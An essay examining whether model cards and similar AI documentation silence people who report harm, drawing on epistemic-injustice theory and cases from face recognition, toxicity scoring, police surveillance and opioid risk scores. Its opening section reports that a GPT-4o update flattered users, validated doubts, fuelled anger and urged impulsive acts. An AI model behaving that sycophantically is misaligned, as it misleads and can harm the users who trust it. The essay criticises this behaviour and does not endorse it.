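OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT‑4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, is a rare case in which a company has publicly described choosing favourable numbers over people's misgivings. The new version turned out to be sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

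Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their responses with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers had tried the model by hand and said that it "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and didn't explicitly identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on their impressions. It went ahead, which it later said "was the wrong call". It finished the release on 25 April and began to reverse it on 28 April.

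The admission is credible because it doesn't flatter the company. But the testers were insiders, experienced model designers whom OpenAI had asked for their opinions. They reported an impression of the model's behaviour, not harm to themselves. A company that can overrule trusted colleagues may overrule strangers even more easily, but this episode doesn't show that.

Some of the numbers came from users, so this was not a simple contest between measurement and experience. The A/B test drew on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used the product. OpenAI had also begun to use the thumbs ratings in training, which it thinks may have helped make the model more sycophantic. So the company gave more weight to quick approval from many users than to considered unease from a few experts.

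Quick approval is a poor guide to this kind of harm. Someone may press thumbs-up when a chatbot praises her plan to quit her job, then regret quitting a month later. ChatGPT has so many users that such cases matter even if they are rare. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier statement about the same update, gives a figure of 500 million users a week. If the model had given harmful encouragement to one in a thousand of them, it would have affected 500,000 people, and the average rating could still have looked excellent.

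OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to block future releases on the basis of qualitative evidence, even when A/B tests look good. The sycophancy tests would measure what made the experts uneasy, which should help if the same fault returns. The second promise, if OpenAI keeps it, matters more for faults that nobody has thought to measure.

Thumbs ratings may also miss the people with the most serious complaints. For *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, a study carried out with the online marketplace eBay, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products with generative AI features. Eight had no way to give feedback on those features. When forms listed possible problems, the lists always covered the quality of the output, such as its accuracy, but only sometimes covered harm, bias or offensive content. The researchers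 also asked 13 eBay users to report imagined problems through a prototype. Some of those with a more serious problem ignored the thumbs at first and looked for another way to report it.

Companies increasingly record incidents that users report, and some build internal databases of them. But Deng and colleagues found that companies tend to involve users late in development and through intermediaries, such as customer-support staff, using channels rarely designed for reports of harm. Even a well-designed channel for user feedback would not give the woman at the workplace gate a thumbs-down button to press.

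## What has happened when people reported harm from an AI system?

Joy Buolamwini got an answer to her complaint about face software after she turned it into a study of 1,270 other people. In a TED talk, she described how the software detected a lighter-skinned friend's face but did not detect hers until she put on a white mask. Once the talk was online, she ran her profile picture through four face-analysis demonstrations. Two failed to detect her face and the other two got her gender wrong. On the project page for MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades*, she recalls wondering whether her unusual features were the cause or whether a larger group would get similar results.

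The developers of one face-recognition system reported 97.35% accuracy on a standard set of celebrity photographs, a figure that a sceptic could have cited when doubting a report of harm. They had not broken down the result by race or gender, and *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) cites an estimate that 77.5% of the people in the set were male and 83.5% were white.

Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set of faces from official photographs of members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type. In April and May 2017 they tested how accurately products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ labeled each face as male or female.

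| Error rate in 2017 | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Buolamwini and Gebru point out that a company could have used the overall figures to argue that its product was ready for sale. Yet darker-skinned women made up 21% of the faces but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. Poorer photographs from the African parliaments might have explained this, so the researchers looked separately at South Africa, where the pictures were good and skin types varied widely. All of Microsoft's errors in the South African set were on darker-skinned women.

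The study measured how well software classified faces by gender, whereas Buolamwini's original complaint was about detection, in which software finds a face in a picture. The study therefore directly supported her complaint about the two demonstrations that got her gender wrong, but only indirectly supported her report about the white mask.

Buolamwini sent her results to all three companies on 22 December 2017. IBM thanked her and said it had been working for nine months on a much more accurate version. Microsoft said it had already taken steps to improve its software. Face++ had not replied by 6 February 2018. If IBM's account is right, it began work months before it saw her results, so the study may not be the only cause of the changes that followed.

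When researchers repeated the test in August 2018, Microsoft, Face++ and IBM had all released new versions. The gap between the best and worst results for the four groups had shrunk from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Amazon's product, which the 2017 test had not covered, misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women. This suggests that publicly naming companies helped, but with no 2017 result for Amazon, it is impossible to say how much its product had improved without that pressure.

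No model card or similar document hindered Buolamwini. In 2017 none of the three companies' documentation gave results on existing tests of gender classification, and Microsoft warned only that its methods "may not always be 100% precise". After the study, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on a replica of the test, while the researchers who repeated the original test measured 16.97%. The figures differed largely because IBM counted only answers to which its software assigned more than 99% confidence, so a woman misclassified with 95% confidence would have been left out of IBM's figure.

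According to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, IBM no longer makes face-recognition or face-analysis software, and Microsoft later announced that it would stop classifying faces by gender.

### Harmless comments that scored as toxic

In 2017 Jigsaw, a unit of Google, developed a toxicity scorer to estimate how likely people were to find an online comment rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make them leave a discussion. Some users found that the first version did badly on words for gay people, and complained. The developer seems to have believed them, and they did not have to run a study of their own. The development team reported the problem itself and published the methods it used to reduce it. Mitchell and colleagues don't say how many users complained, or whether they were gay people whose comments had been blocked or programmers trying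 out the software.

The likely cause was the training data, which came from forums such as Wikipedia and the *New York Times* comment pages. Real comments that mention certain groups are unusually likely to be abusive, so a system trained on them can learn to treat a group's name as a sign of abuse. The team tested for this with artificial sentences that were identical except for the identity word.

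The model card uses a measure called pinned AUC. Ordinary AUC ("area under the curve") is the share of all possible pairs of one abusive and one harmless comment in which the abusive comment gets the higher score. The team needed more than ordinary AUC, as an invented example with four comments shows.

| Comment | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Abuse that contains the word "gay" | 0.9 |
| Harmless comment that contains the word "gay" | 0.6 |
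| Other abuse | 0.5 |
| Other harmless comment | 0.1 |

Of the two comments that contain "gay", the abusive one scores higher, so the AUC for that group is a perfect 1. The AUC for the other two comments is also 1. When all four are ranked together, the AUC falls to 0.75, because the harmless comment about being gay scores higher than the other abusive comment, so one of the four pairs of abusive and harmless comments is in the wrong order. A website that removed everything above 0.55 would delete that harmless comment and leave the other abusive one up. Pinned AUC detects this fault because it tests each group's comments against a set that includes the other groups' comments.

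On this measure, the fifth version of the system did much better than the first on the words users had complained about. The card also says nobody should use the system for fully automated moderation. A user whose posts disappeared without human review could have quoted that instruction to the website.

The card is less useful to people with a different complaint. According to the card, the artificial sentences cover only a small set of very specific comments. They show the effect of swapping one identity word for another, but they don't test dialect. If the system kept flagging someone's harmless comments because she wrote in African American English, she would find nothing in the card to support her. A moderator who saw good results for words about race might even take them as a reason to doubt her. The results also stop at the fifth version, the latest when Mitchell and colleagues wrote.

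### Police facial recognition in Britain

On 23 February 2024 the Metropolitan Police used live facial recognition near London Bridge to compare the faces of people walking past with a watchlist. The system matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, with a picture of his brother, who was on the list. According to the press summary of the High Court's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), officers stopped and questioned Thompson, asked him to prove who he was, and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give his fingerprints. He says the experience left him distressed, angry and afraid that it would happen again.

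When officers stopped him on the street, they gave more weight to the match than to his word about his own identity, but the authorities later accepted his account. According to an analysis of the court case by Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues, the police paid him an undisclosed settlement. They also replaced the policy in force at the time of the stop.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, then challenged the new policy in court, arguing that it gave the police too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to look for. In April 2026 the court ruled against them. The judges excluded or gave no weight to large parts of Carlo's statements about what she had seen at police operations, on the grounds that she had become an advocate and was offering opinion. They also refused to admit a professor's expert reports on how widely and effectively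 the police used the technology, which they considered irrelevant to the legal question of whether the policy set clear enough limits. The treatment of Carlo's evidence therefore does not necessarily show that the court preferred measurement to experience. Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy* quotes Carlo as saying that she and Thompson planned to appeal.

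The police rely on a 2023 laboratory evaluation by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, to show that they meet their legal duties on equality. It found no statistically significant differences between the races and genders it tested when the system reported only matches that scored at least 0.6 for similarity. Thompson's lawyers did not challenge the test, and the judges remarked that they had only "faintly asserted" the risk of racial discrimination. Oswald and colleagues object that differences too small to be statistically significant can still cause unfairness, and that the test does not show how the system performs on the street.

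The system confused Thompson with his wanted brother. Any face-recognition software has difficulty telling close relatives apart, so even an excellent average result in a test on unrelated people would not measure the risk to someone who looks like a wanted relative.

### A bias that nobody had complained about

British police also use facial recognition after a crime, searching for faces similar to an unknown suspect's among more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The search software is different from the software that misidentified Thompson. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the search software on pictures of 401 people, mostly recruited from agencies for actors and extras, along with some police cadets. The laboratory mixed their photographs with about 180,000 real custody images.

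In the simplest form of the test, where the person was in the database, the software ranked the right photograph first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. But the police may also search for someone who is not in the database, and then every face the software returns belongs to an innocent person. To limit this, they can ignore candidates whose similarity score is below a set threshold.

| Threshold | Right person found | False matches, everyone | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
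|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 8.4% | 14.9% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

The false-match columns show how often a search for someone who was not in the database still returned at least one candidate. At a threshold of 0.8, an official could truthfully have said that the software found the right person 99% of the time, even though one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the database produced a false match.

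The people at risk are those whose custody photographs a search returns by mistake, and they usually belong to the same group as the suspect. The National Physical Laboratory estimated what would happen if the suspects resembled the people police arrest. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women would make up 9% of the top false candidates, although they account for about 1% of the arrests in the calculation. Asian men would make up 27%, against about 7% of arrests. The laboratory adds that the mix of people police search for can affect who is falsely listed more than the algorithm's bias does.

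Someone who appears on such a list may never find out, so she can hardly complain. In this case, measurement revealed a danger that people's reports probably would not have. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that by November 2025 forces had recorded no wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knows how many people police had questioned by mistake. DIGIT quotes the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, whose members oversee police forces, as saying that the lack of evidence of harm in any individual case was "more by luck than design".

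According to Wilding and Boffey, police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and their national council raised the threshold to a level that greatly reduced it. The share of searches with a potential match fell from 56% to 14%, and forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results of limited benefit. The council reversed its decision a month after raising the threshold.

The forces had a serious reason to object, because a higher threshold also hides some correct matches. At 0.9, the software missed about 8% of the people it should have found in the laboratory's test, and real crime-scene pictures are often worse than the test's. But a fall in potential matches does not show how many useful leads the police lost, because some of the missing matches would have been false. In effect, the forces' own experience of the software outweighed a safeguard based on a test.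 Officers who complained got a change within weeks, while people at risk of a false match had no chance to object, because the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, did not publish the findings until December 2025.

Even the data-protection regulator, the ICO, had not been told. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this "disappointing", given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. In her answer in *Police* (2025), the minister Sarah Jones said the Home Office had commissioned the test so that forces could assure themselves they were meeting their equality duty.

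The Home Office said in a summary of its *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* that it had bought a new algorithm with settings that showed no significant variation between groups. The police reissued their guidance and updated their equality assessments. The Home Office also told Wilding and Boffey that trained officers carefully review results before anyone takes further action.

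Later evidence weakens that last assurance. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), summarising a *Guardian* story, quotes the police inspectorate as finding that some investigators did not know a match is only a lead, not evidence. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on matches and took inappropriate action. A week before the inspectorate's report, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced new laws and an independent watchdog.

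### Risk scores that outrank patients

A match on a police camera made officers doubt Thompson's word. Pozzi (2023), in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, argues that software can do the same to patients. Her example is Kathryn, whom a US hospital discharged in July 2020 while her condition was still precarious. The hospital told her she was probably unaware of "how high some risk scores are in your chart". The scores came from NarxCare, software that estimates how likely a patient is to misuse opioids. Kathryn knew she was not addicted and had never misused drugs, but she could not persuade anyone, and pharmacies turned her away too. Pozzi takes the story from a magazine article and doesn't give the hospital's side, so it is more useful as an illustration of her argument than as proof.

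The argument starts from the fact that doctors can't check everything patients tell them. If a patient says her arm hurts and an X-ray shows a broken bone, her credibility hardly matters. But if she has chronic pain, her word may be the only evidence, and the doctor needs some way to decide whether to trust it. To decide whom to trust, people rely on signs that Fricker calls markers of trustworthiness. One of her examples is being a gentleman in seventeenth-century England. Pozzi argues that the risk score has become another such marker, and that it is a bad one.

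One of her reasons is that the score is based on patterns across many people and may not fit the individual. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 50 misuse opioids, and the software flags 40 of them along with 95 of the other 950. It catches most of the misuse and clears 90% of the patients who do not misuse opioids. But 95 of the 135 flagged patients, or 70%, do not misuse opioids, so a doctor who disbelieved every flagged patient would be wrong about most of them.

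Pozzi also objects that the score can draw on a patient's criminal history, which puts racial minorities at a disadvantage because US police watch them more closely. The company that owns the software will not reveal how much weight each factor carries, so neither the patient nor the doctor can properly challenge the result. An unprejudiced colleague can in principle correct a prejudiced doctor's decision, but a colleague who consults the same software sees the same score.

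It is harder to establish how often doctors disbelieve patients because of a score. Pozzi cites a study by Leichtling and colleagues in which clinicians said they declined to prescribe to new patients with worrying profiles in drug-monitoring programmes, unless the patient had an acute condition they could verify. But a profile can contain a record of past prescriptions, which is much better evidence than an opaque score. Doctors also risk legal action if the authorities think they prescribe too much, so a doctor might believe a patient completely and still refuse her the drug to protect himself. In that case, the refusal would harm her just as much without involving a credibility deficit.

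There is also good reason for some caution, because the software is a response to an opioid epidemic and a doctor who believes every patient who asks for opioids will sometimes feed an addiction. Pozzi accepts that doctors may disregard a patient's testimony when they have valid reasons to distrust it, but she argues that the score is not a valid reason. Her argument would be weaker if the company published its methods and independent tests showed that the score was accurate for patients like Kathryn.

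In this case Kathryn's account was discounted because of the model's output, and the model's documentation played no part. Better documentation might even have helped her. If the company had published a model card with the share of flagged patients who turn out not to misuse opioids, she could have shown it to her doctor.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

Users protested when OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (Bye and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports an estimate that the decision affected 800,000 users. Those who objected said they knew what they had been talking to and that something in the conversations had mattered to them. Bye and Kuhlmann argue that the response treated these accounts as evidence of dangerous dependency rather than as testimony about a loss.

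The protests only partly fit the definition of a report of harm, because the users were complaining about losing an AI system, not about what it had done to them. But they also objected that the company had drawn them into a continuing relationship with the product and then withdrawn it. This complaint was about how the product was designed and run, and the users were well placed to describe the effects.

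Bye and Kuhlmann presume that people are competent to report their own experience, and that anyone who wants to override such a report must give them a reason. In their view, institutions reverse this presumption for people who form attachments to AI, and then leave them no clear way to regain their credibility. If a user says that she is not deluded, others may take her denial as a further sign of delusion. Bye and Kuhlmann think this does the most harm to people whose judgement others already doubt, such as neurodivergent people and those in crisis. They argue that some of these people would talk to no one if they didn't talk to an AI.

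Their evidence about the reaction to the protests is weaker than their argument. It consists of work by Silberling and by Eom, Renner and Chinn, and includes no reply from OpenAI to its users. This work suggests that some commentators treated the protests as a symptom, but it does not show that the company disbelieved anyone. OpenAI could have accepted all the complaints as true and still retired the model for other reasons.

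Dependence is a serious concern in its own right. Bye and Kuhlmann accept that people who see human qualities in these systems can become confused, dependent or too trusting, and that a duty of care towards them is "non-negotiable". Companies can profit from keeping people engaged, so they may have designed their products to encourage attachment, and a user may not realise how much of what she feels results from that design. Children and people in crisis are especially at risk from a product that appears to care about them.

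GPT-4o gave people particular reason to worry because OpenAI had already withdrawn a sycophantic update to it in April 2025. A sycophantic model could leave users worse off even if they were sincerely grateful for it. Someone who depends on something is often a poor judge of whether it is good for her, and may protest losing a harmful habit as strongly as a helpful one. So OpenAI could not have shown that the model was safe by counting the users who loved it.

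This is a good reason to doubt some of what the users said, but not all of it. If a woman says she has lost something she valued, a listener can take that as true, because she is describing her own experience and it is hard to imagine what evidence could show she is wrong. If she adds that the model was good for her, the listener can still investigate that claim, because other people may know things that count against it, such as that she had stopped sleeping or seeing her friends.

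Bye and Kuhlmann make a similar point with a comparison to addictive drugs. Most people who take such a drug do not become dependent, so doctors screen each patient instead of presuming that all are compromised. The comparison works well for a doctor or therapist assessing one person, but a company can't easily examine 800,000 users, and a decision to keep or retire a model applies to all of them. Governments face the same difficulty. Bye and Kuhlmann report that after China banned the deliberate engineering of emotional dependence in 2026, major platforms removed their companion features entirely. That may have protected some dependent users, but people who had come to no harm lost the features too.

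### Which complaints involved a model card?

Only the complaint about the toxicity scorer concerned a model whose card dealt with the problem. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that card after users had complained, and its results supported the complaint. The sample card for the smile detector cites Buolamwini and Gebru's study, but only as a warning, since the study tested other models. The systems themselves produced the match that led police to stop Thompson and the score that counted against Kathryn. The protests over GPT-4o were about the loss of a product and what people's attachment to it meant.

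Among the other cases, the laboratory reports on police software most resemble model cards, because they give results by group and by threshold. The police used one report to show that they were meeting their equality duties. But Thompson had already received a settlement, and nobody used the report to deny that the cameras had mistaken him for his brother.

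## Do model cards quiet or smother testimony in Dotson's sense?

Widder's interviews, the counts of published model cards and the best-known complaints about AI systems contain no clear case of a model card quieting or smothering anyone. Whether a card could do so depends on what someone means by saying that model cards silence people:

- The card itself silences people.
- People who rely on the card silence others.
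- The card helps to produce the ignorance from which silencing follows.

On Dotson's account, a model card cannot itself silence anyone. Silencing happens when an audience fails to do its part in an exchange, and a card is the developer's testimony, not an audience. But people who rely on a card can be an audience, and the card can affect what they know.

### Quieting at the workplace gate

Suppose the woman whom the gate keeps rejecting complains to her manager, who looks up the 98% in the model card and sends her away. She has tried to testify to a hearer, but he quiets her only if he also fails to recognise her as a knower, which takes more than disbelieving her. If he says she must have miscounted but asks for the dates so that he can check the gate's log, he is still treating her as someone who knows things. He fails to recognise her as a knower if he assumes that only the developer's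 engineers can know whether the gate works, because then nothing she says will count.

*Preventing the Epistemic Harm of Testimonial Injustice in Lay Witness Credibility Assessments* (Burlando-Salazar, 2023) recounts a very similar example by the philosopher Veronica Ivy. Victoria, a trans woman, tells her colleague Susan that a co-worker, James, kept misgendering her at an office party. Susan replies that Victoria must have misheard, because James has won a university diversity award for supporting queer issues. Burlando-Salazar thinks Susan quiets Victoria. James may deserve his award, just as the 98% may be accurate, but Susan uses general evidence about James to overrule Victoria about particular remarks that Victoria heard and Susan did not. Susan does the silencing and uses the award as a respectable-sounding reason, and a manager could use a model card in the same way.

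Dotson also requires the audience's failure to come from pernicious ignorance. A manager who doesn't understand averages can meet this condition without prejudice, because the gap in his knowledge is lasting and harms the woman. However, Dotson's own example of quieting involves stereotypes about Black women, whereas this manager has a false belief about a gate. If he would believe a visiting engineer who reported being rejected by the gate eleven times, then his poor grasp of averages could not be the whole reason he disbelieved the woman.

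Dotson distinguishes a single instance of silencing from a practice of silencing, in which audiences fail speakers repeatedly and reliably because of widespread ignorance. A standard document is therefore more worrying than one manager's mistake, because a developer gives the same card to every customer. If managers at 300 workplaces took "98%" to mean that the gate works for everybody, they would all dismiss the same complaint.

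Nobody has shown that managers read cards this way, or that many read them at all. The rise in downloads that Liang and colleagues measured suggests that some people respond to cards, but their experiment did not involve anyone with a complaint. The claim that people quiet others by relying on model cards is therefore plausible but undocumented.

### How a card could keep its readers ignorant

Part of the claim about ignorance has more evidence. Researchers who counted what published cards cover found little specific information about harm and no regular mention of complaints. A manager who knew only what was in a typical card would therefore not know whether anyone had complained before. He would find it easier to blame the user than if he knew that many others had made the same complaint.

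But these counts measure only what the cards leave out. Those omissions would lead to silencing only if readers relied on the card instead of looking elsewhere, and then failed to recognise complainants as knowers because they lacked the missing information.

It also matters what readers would have known without the card. A manager who had only the 2017 documentation for the face-analysis products that Buolamwini and Gebru tested would have known less than one whose card reported high error rates for darker-skinned women. A good card therefore reduces ignorance about the groups in its tests. It could increase ignorance about other harms if readers assumed there had been no complaints because the card mentioned none, but no one seems to have tested whether readers assume this.

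### Institutions as hearers

An organisation can use a document in a procedure for hearing people, even though the document itself can't hear anyone. Anderson (2012) argues in *Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions* that standards of justice apply to systems for gathering and assessing testimony as well as to individual listeners. Christman (2012) explains in *Comments on Elizabeth Anderson, “Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions”* that Anderson separates transactional injustice, which one person commits against another, from structural injustice, which arises from how a society or institution works. Structural injustice can result from habits that are harmless in any one conversation.

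Schlüter (2021), in *Resisting Epistemic Injustices*, describes how people judge credibility by markers such as academic degrees or "correct" pronunciation. If some groups have less access to education, listeners will believe their members too little even when they apply these markers equally to everyone. She also writes that people favour the testimony of their own group, and that those who spend time together come to interpret the world in similar ways, which makes outsiders' accounts harder for them to understand.

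A company could create the same problem with a sensible rule. Suppose its complaints team investigates a fault only if the person reporting it supplies a test that reproduces it. Programmers can usually do this, but most people whom a gate turns away cannot. Suppose the team also closes any complaint about a wrongful refusal if the overall refusal rate is still within the 2% on the model card. It would then close the complaints of all twenty people whom the gate always rejects, even if no one on the team was prejudiced. On Anderson's view, the procedure itself could be unjust. The company would be the hearer, and it would be using the card to help decide whom to hear.

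Burlando-Salazar mainly examines how American court rules can quiet and smother lay witnesses, who testify about what they saw or experienced rather than as experts. Lawyers choose the questions, and witnesses have to fit what they know into the answers. In one Californian case, Nickolas Saba said he had tried his best to find another flat but couldn't because of high rents, a shortage of flats and his poor health. The opposing lawyer asked whether he could have found one by searching eight hours a day for a year, then suggested he had put his son's health at risk.

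Burlando-Salazar also gives a hypothetical example. Josie injures herself at someone's swimming pool and wants to claim for lost earnings, including her income from sex work. Her lawyer suggests leaving that income out because he expects the judge and jury to take it badly. If she agrees, she has cut her testimony to suit them before meeting them.

These examples illustrate how an institution's rules can shape testimony before anyone judges it. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens, because Burlando-Salazar relies on invented cases and his own reading of real ones. For example, he makes the reasonable guess that Aimee Stephens, a transgender woman whose dismissal from a funeral home led to a Supreme Court case, would likely have hesitated to describe the full extent of the discrimination.

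Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a lay witness must have personal knowledge of the matter, so first-hand experience qualifies her to testify. A judge or jury then has to decide what her evidence is worth. The model card template gives a complainant's first-hand experience no such standing, and publishing a card does not require anyone to decide whether a complaint is true.

### Would a page of test results make someone hold back?

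Smothering is harder to attribute to a model card because it requires the audience to demonstrate its incompetence to the speaker. Many affected people don't know which model a system uses, and most probably never see its card, so the card can hardly discourage them from speaking.

Suppose the woman at the gate does find the card. It contains error rates and an email address for further information, but doesn't mention complaints. That isn't enough for her to conclude that the developer couldn't understand her. She could reasonably suppose that complaints go to another department. People don't assume from a car's technical specifications that the manufacturer will ignore a report of brake failure.

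A complaint form would be a stronger sign than a model card, because a person who opens one has come to report something and can see at once what kinds of problem the company expects. Some of the feedback forms that Frik and colleagues inspected listed problems with output quality but had no option for harm.

Documents can encourage people to speak, as posters and brochures about domestic violence did for some patients, but it doesn't follow that the lack of such a document discourages them from speaking. On Beecroft's looser version of Dotson's condition, a card containing only test results could be enough for smothering, but so could almost any document that doesn't mention complaints.

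The condition that testimony must be unsafe and risky is easier to meet. If the manager misunderstands the woman, he may conclude that she is inventing excuses for being late or that the guards were right to suspect her, and she could lose her job. Many other complaints about AI carry little risk. If a toxicity scorer blocks someone's harmless comment, they can usually complain safely from home. But if it blocked the comment because of the word "gay", a user in a country that punishes homosexuality might have to put himself at risk to explain the problem.

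Dotson's remaining condition is that the incompetence follows, or appears to follow, from pernicious ignorance. A developer that has never asked how its gates affect people's working lives may well have this kind of ignorance. Alternatively, the developer may keep a full file of complaints separately from the card. The woman can't tell which is true, but Dotson's condition requires only that the incompetence appear to follow from such ignorance.

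The nearest documented case is the virtual-reality developer in Widder's study, who did not press her point about skin colour because she feared how her colleagues would react. Her restraint looks like smothering. The reply that nobody had asked for the feature resembles quieting, because she had asked for it.

Widder uses neither term, so both descriptions are interpretations based on Dotson's conditions. They would be wrong if her colleagues fully understood her and decided that the feature cost too much. She also complained to colleagues, and no model card was involved. The case suggests that people who build AI can quiet and smother testimony without a card, which makes it harder to attribute the same behaviour elsewhere to cards.

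An experiment could test whether model cards themselves affect what people report. Researchers could recruit people who had trouble with the same system and ask each in confidence what had happened. They could then show half of them a card with only test results, and the other half the same card with an added section on past complaints and how the developer responded. Everyone would then write a report to the developer. If those who saw only test results left out more of what they had said in confidence, that would be good evidence that a card's contents can make people hold back.

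### Concepts that may fit better

In *Engaging Epistemically with the Other* (2022), Carmona discusses other ways of excluding people from the exchange of knowledge, including Fricker's pre-emptive testimonial injustice, Carmona's own testimonial void, and what Steers-McCrum calls self-appointed speaking-for. In 2012, Gaile Pohlhaus introduced willful hermeneutical ignorance ("hermeneutical" means to do with interpreting experience) in *Relational Knowing and Epistemic Injustice*, and Dotson added contributory injustice in *A Cautionary Tale*.

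| Concept | Definition | What it would predict about model cards |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-emptive testimonial injustice | Prejudice prevents an exchange in advance, so that nobody asks a person what she knows | Developers write cards without asking affected people about their experience |
| Testimonial void | Someone withholds information because of a faulty assumption that the other person could do nothing useful with it | Developers don't write cards for affected people, or don't show them the results |
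| Self-appointed speaking-for | Someone speaks for a person or group without their authorisation | Cards describe what communities suffer or want in words that those communities have not approved |
| Willful hermeneutical ignorance | People in dominant positions refuse to acknowledge ways of understanding that marginalised people have developed from experience | Developers keep their own categories of harm after affected people have explained better ones |
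| Contributory injustice | Marginalised people have adequate concepts, but their audience insists on its own prejudiced ones and so fails to take up what they contribute | Developers leave reports out of cards, or distort them, because the reports do not fit the existing categories |

Pre-emptive injustice fits the evidence about omission best, because the template doesn't ask developers to collect anyone's account of harm. An example in Fricker's essay *Silence and Institutional Prejudice* separates never being asked from being disbelieved. In 1993 a gang of white teenagers murdered Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager, at a London bus stop. The main witness was his friend Duwayne Brooks, also Black. The police assumed there had been a fight, and the only senior officer there before the ambulance came did not try to find out from Brooks what had happened. The police also mistook his distress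 for hostility and did not properly believe what he did tell them.

Fricker says the police silenced Brooks both by not asking him what he knew and by dismissing what he did say. These failures correspond to the two questions about model cards. A developer that never asks for reports of harm may commit the first, and a manager who uses the card to dismiss a report may commit the second. The officers' later treatment of Brooks's statements could not have shown how much he would have said if they had asked him.

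Calling the omission a pre-emptive injustice requires evidence of prejudice, however, and a developer may leave testimony out because the template doesn't mention it. Luzzi notes that James Bohman attributes testimonial injustice to domination, a feature of social structure, rather than to identity prejudice. On that view, the omission could be unjust because developers decide whose evidence counts and affected people have no way to challenge them. Bohman's view fits model cards better than Fricker's original one, but critics would have to defend it before calling the cards unjust.

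The idea of a testimonial void draws attention to the cards' readers. It requires the assumption that people couldn't use the information withheld from them. One of Carmona's examples is Franco's Spain, where girls had a separate curriculum that prepared them to be wives and mothers. Another is *The Talented Mr Ripley*, in which the men agree not to tell Marge the sordid facts about her fiancé's life because they think she needs protection. The European Union's form for documenting AI models leaves affected people out of its intended readership, and the Home Office kept the results of its face-recognition test from the public for months. Neither is necessarily a testimonial void, because a developer could withhold information to keep it secret, to avoid embarrassment or because a document has a narrow legal purpose, even if it thought people could understand the information.

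The category of self-appointed speaking-for is probably too broad. Steers-McCrum's standard example is a man who orders for his date in a restaurant before she can answer the waiter. A developer who writes that a community wants a product, without asking anyone in it, does something similar. But a developer who warns that the software often fails on darker skin is reporting a fault, and users would be worse off if the developer had to get a community's permission first.

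Willful hermeneutical ignorance and contributory injustice both apply to people who understand their own experience well. *Two kinds of unknowing* (2011), by the philosopher Rebecca Mason, argues that dominant groups can silence marginalised people who already have good ways of explaining what happens to them. The virtual-reality developer had a clear account of what was wrong with the hands. If her colleagues understood it and refused to consider it, they showed willful hermeneutical ignorance. If her account had no effect because they could think only in terms of what customers had requested, that is closer to contributory injustice.

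The toxicity scorer is only a partial case of contributory injustice. Its model card reduced users' complaints to scores, but the development team took up the users' main point.

Christman argues that nobody can assume in advance that an excluded view expresses a genuine interest. His example is people who want surgeons to amputate a healthy limb because it does not feel like their own, and who say that doctors have not properly heard them. Christman doesn't know whether the doctors lack a concept they need or have rightly refused an unusual wish. AI developers face the same uncertainty when users say that retiring a chatbot has deprived them of a companion. They can't know that the existing categories of harm are adequate until they have listened, though they may then decide to keep those categories.

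### How AI researchers have used these ideas

Miragoli (2024), in *Conformism, Ignorance & Injustice*, concludes that "quieting" doesn't quite fit what an AI system can do to a speaker. In his invented example, Negasi, an Ethiopian man, applies for asylum in Germany. His story is true and he has the right credentials, but an automated system rejects him because it learned prejudices from its training data. Miragoli thinks that what matters in quieting is that the audience doesn't recognise what the speaker is doing, as when men treat a woman's contribution to a discussion as a mere expression of feeling. The system recognises Negasi's application as an application but denies him the result he was entitled to, which Miragoli calls testimonial spurning.

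The distinction would apply to many companies' complaints systems. If the company behind the gate gives the woman's complaint a reference number, assigns it to an employee and closes it because the gate is 98% accurate, the company has recognised it as a complaint. On Miragoli's account, the company has still spurned her if she was entitled to a remedy.

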